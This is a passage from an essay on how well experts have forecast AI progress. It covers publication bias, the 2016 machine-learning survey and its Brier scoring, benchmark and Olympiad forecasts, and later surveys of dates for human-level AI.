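Even a perfect search finds only the people who chose to publish. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers with opinions like those in Michie's poll, the people who expect AI soon might be much keener to say so in print.

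| Expected wait | Researchers | Share who publish | Published forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 27 | 1 in 3 | 9 |
| 50 years | 32 | 1 in 16 | 2 |
| 100 years | 41 | 1 in 41 | 1 |

The median researcher expects to wait 50 years, but the median published forecast is 20 years, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind. A larger sample wouldn't close the gap, because a field of 1,000 people with the same habits would publish 120 forecasts with the same 20-year median.

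The real effect is probably smaller. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. About half of the surveys gave clearly later dates, and the rest gave about the same dates. The comparison may understate the difference because it counts Kruel's interviews as both surveys and statements, so some answers were partly compared with themselves.

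The difference looks much larger for the pioneers' generation. The seven AI researchers in the cleaned list who made predictions before 2000 gave a median date of 1988, whereas the median answer in Michie's poll corresponds to 2022. Seven people are too few for a precise comparison, and some of them wrote before the poll. But anyone who relies on the researchers who volunteered a date will be wrong by decades about what experts of that era expected.

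The collections contain few predictions from the years between the poll and the chess match. Muehlhauser knows of no survey of experts on human-level AI between 1972 and 2005, and the original list had only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992. Two were by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate for the brain. Most working AI researchers of 1990 left no predicted date, so the Edmonton poll of 1989 is a better guide to what specialists expected in those years, though it covered only chess.

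## Milestone forecasts since 2016 and how they turned out

Few experts of the 1970s or 1990s put a probability on a milestone, so we mostly have to infer their surprise from dates, bets and remarks. In May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, hundreds of researchers in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples) gave probabilities for 32 defined tasks. Enough time has passed to score many of their answers.

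### The survey of 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 (21%) answered. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so people with strong views about it had no special reason to reply.

The survey used two kinds of question about dates. Some respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. A consistent person would give the same forecast either way, but the two groups' answers differed. "High-level machine intelligence", the survey's version of human-level AI, means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who named years gave it a 50% chance within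 40 years, but those asked for the probability within 40 years said only 30%. If the yearly chance is constant, 30% in 40 years implies a median wait of 78 years, nearly twice as long.

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves from both forms, which gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 45 years, or by 2061. They asked a smaller group when machines could take over every occupation, and the same method gave 122 years. This gap makes little sense, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, compared with 74 for those from North America.

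At least 24 randomly chosen respondents forecast each of the 32 milestones. One milestone was to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. According to the question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee about 50,000 in his life. The averaged curves put this milestone 17.6 years away, in about 2034, but respondents who named a year gave a median of 8.5 years. Another milestone was to answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access. Five years after Watson's victory, researchers thought this would take another 7.2 years.

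### Ten milestones out of 32

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score,

B = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²,

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Saying 50% every time gives 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives 0.33 on average.

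Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 milestone forecasts in February 2023, before most of today's systems existed. The experts had forecast when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a well-resourced laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. He therefore allowed a year's delay and checked the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He judged that 10 milestones had been reached, while the experts had expected about 9.

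| Chance the experts gave | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The experts' calibration looks decent, although the bottom two rows contain only eight milestones, too few for a real test. Levermore gave the experts a Brier score of 0.21 and concluded that they did a fairly good job.

That seems a little generous. Someone who gave every milestone the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although they would have needed to know in advance that 10 of the 32 would arrive. Levermore rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%, but this didn't hurt the experts' score, which is 0.22 if we interpolate between their stated points instead. Shuffling their rounded forecasts among the milestones gives a worse score, about 0.27 on average, so the experts did have some idea of which tasks would come first.

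Levermore also tested whether the experts had been too hopeful or too cautious overall. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Much of that difference comes from his rounding, and interpolating instead gives 0.23 and 0.25. Either way, there was no sign by early 2023 that these experts were generally underestimating AI.

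### Did a machine learn to sort?

Some of these judgements are open to dispute. The sorting milestone, which the experts put 6.2 years away, required a program to learn to sort lists of numbers much larger than any it had trained on, without being given the form of the solution. It did not test speed, since computers had sorted quickly for decades. One critic objected strongly to counting large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Such a model may have read thousands of descriptions of sorting algorithms, which is arguably the same as being given the form of the solution. But Levermore's evidence came from a different kind of system, and the critic deferred to him after reading a draft.

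The dispute makes no difference to the Brier score. The rounded forecast was 50%, which costs 0.25 whether the event happens or not.

The milestone on explaining a program's moves in a game matters more, because its rounded forecast was only 10%. A commenter in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* wanted to count it as met. The reasons included a Meta program that had beaten people at Diplomacy, a board game that involves negotiation, and a chess game in which ChatGPT had explained its moves, at least until it began making impossible ones. Levermore counted the milestone as met. Counting it as unmet would have improved the experts' score from 0.21 to 0.19, so one debatable judgement can affect the score about as much as any skill the experts showed.

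### Games came late and language came early

Experts had given seven milestones a chance of between 50% and 89%, and four of these had not been reached: beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2, beating the best players of Angry Birds, learning Atari games in twenty minutes and folding laundry. Three of the four involve video games. Researchers who had just watched AlphaGo win may have expected machines to master other games quickly too.

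Respondents who named a year gave AI an even chance of reaching the Angry Birds milestone within four years and a 90% chance within six. Interpolation gives about an 80% chance by the time of the tally, so the failure to reach it had about a 20% chance, equivalent to 2.3 bits of surprise. Perhaps few laboratories cared enough to try. The survey question was whether the task was feasible, but Levermore could only check whether somebody had publicly done it.

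The six milestones that AI reached earlier than the experts had thought likely included transcribing speech, writing simple programs and answering open-ended questions. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the experts got the total number of milestones about right.

### The MATH benchmark

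Most later forecasts have been about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. One of these, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics contests. In August 2021, the best program solved 6.9% of them. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts that month from professional forecasters, who expected the best program to solve 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. In June 2022 the best program solved 50.3%, so progress they had expected to take nearly four years took less than one.

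The record result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the best score on the due date would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. Forecasters had no long history of scores to extrapolate from, and progress came in one jump. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, but overestimated it on a test of recognising images altered to fool the program.

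Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reported that MATH scores had reached 69.6% by June 2023, close to the middle of his own forecast. He also changed his mind about AI experts. A year earlier, he had thought they were even worse at forecasting than the professional forecasters, but he had based that view on hallway conversations. When experts gave formal forecasts, with a small financial incentive, they did well. He suspected they had put more effort into these, though experts willing to register a forecast may also be better forecasters than those who aren't.

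### A gold medal in mathematics

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in AI or other risks, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* said his company's model had two sessions of four and a half hours, the same as the students, with no tools or internet. The table gives the probabilities forecasters assigned to this and three benchmark results, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting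 tournament?*, and converts them into bits.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |
| MATH score | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| MMLU score | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |

Both groups underestimated progress all four times, but the experts were much less surprised than the superforecasters. The four results are hardly independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. The machine-learning researchers of 2016 had been cautious about a comparable milestone, matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. Those who named a year gave it a 10% chance within 15 years and a 50% chance within 35.

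By the time of the contest, the surprise had partly worn off, as it had with Deep Blue. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that an already public model could solve one of that year's medium-difficulty problems, given four attempts, and earn partial credit on two easier ones. The medal was a big surprise by 2022 expectations, but a modest step from what models could do in the spring of 2025.

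The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so the tournament doesn't show that forecasters are pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

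### Coding forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected that in 2026 the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and that the figure would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

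The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but the size of the error is less clear. According to a reader's comment on the institute's article, the test had only 15 problems. The forecast of 14% is about two problems and the actual score of 33% is five, so the experts were three problems short. The reader added that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems solved by at least one model by only two.

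A forecast from the following spring is harder to excuse. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a human expert would need. At an 80% success rate, the figure was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

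Another group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses predictions by 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Most had a few years' experience in the field, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
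| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were nearly right about two of the benchmarks, too optimistic about one and too cautious about the other two, so recent progress did not surprise everybody who follows AI. However, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so the results don't support that longer-range forecast.

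### The latest dates for human-level AI

The 2016 survey's organisers have repeated it three times. The table shows the year by which respondents thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing. The figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

| Survey | Date for human-level AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
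| 2022 | 2059 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years |

The forecast date barely changed for six years, then moved twelve years earlier in a single year. Grace and colleagues put the change at 13 years in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, compared with 738 in 2022.

The organisers ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. They analysed 1,580 responses, and only about 10% of those invited replied. They think the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less. Respondents were again inconsistent, putting the automation of all occupations in 2098, 56 years after human-level AI.

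More recent surveys don't all give earlier dates. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Here AGI means a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This target is in most respects easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, yet the experts' date for it is eight years later.

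Part of the explanation is that the panel had to predict when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, and people may take years to agree. The experts' 50% date of 2050 and 75% date of 2065 also assume that this agreement comes before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the 50% date would be about 2057, by a rough calculation.

The newest and weakest survey is from early October 2026, when the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had worked on papers about AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, which puts the median only slightly more than two years away. The survey defined AGI as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for.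 It is much easier to argue that today's systems meet this definition than that they meet the institute's. But 52.4% of the same researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of those expecting it soon were presumably counting on one.

### High scores and practical use

Benchmark forecasts may mislead us about how wrong experts were, because a high score doesn't guarantee that a system is useful. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. It quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming impressive at the rate the optimists predicted, but useful at the slower rate the sceptics predicted. The revenue figures are evidence against his view, since people paid for AI at nearly twice the rate that even these optimistic forecasters expected.

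It has become hard to tell whether a milestone has been reached, as in research mathematics. In 2016, experts thought it would take machines 43 years to prove publishable theorems routinely and without help. In a 2026 test that mathematicians designed, the best model got six or seven of ten research-level questions basically right. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* still described such models as useful but deeply flawed assistants.

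Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives an example of the same difficulty. In January its author predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A few months later, after news that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided she had been wrong. On closer inspection she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed, whereas Kasparov's defeat had been clear.

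### What this says about earlier experts

We can infer little from the recent errors about whether experts of the 1970s or 1990s were too cautious, because experts don't always underestimate machines. John McCarthy and his friends lost their chess bet because they expected too much of programs, and the 2016 respondents overestimated how well programs would do at video games. The worst recent errors were also in forecasts for the next few years of a boom, whereas the computer scientists polled in 1972 were often looking decades ahead.

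The recent surveys are more useful for judging how far to trust the old answers. The 1972 poll asked how many years human-level AI would take, and in 2016 a similar form of question gave earlier dates than asking for a probability. If the poll had asked for the chance of success within 50 years, the typical answer might well have been below 50%. The effect isn't universal. Levermore compared the two forms for ten of the 2016 milestones, and asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five, the same for three and an earlier one for two. Still, the poll's median of 50 years could be off by a large factor for reasons unrelated to what the respondents knew about computers.

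Steinhardt's experience with hallway conversations is a reason to discount casual remarks to reporters, such as Piet Hut's estimate of a hundred years for Go. Hut might have given a different number if he had been paid for accuracy and spent an hour on the question.

Forecasts that extended a measured trend seem to have done better across the decades. Miles Brundage, who had argued that AlphaGo was roughly on schedule, scored his own AI forecasts for 2017 in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) and got a Brier score of 0.22. He found that he had done best where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he had relied on a few bullish experts. David Levy's chess forecasts follow the same pattern.
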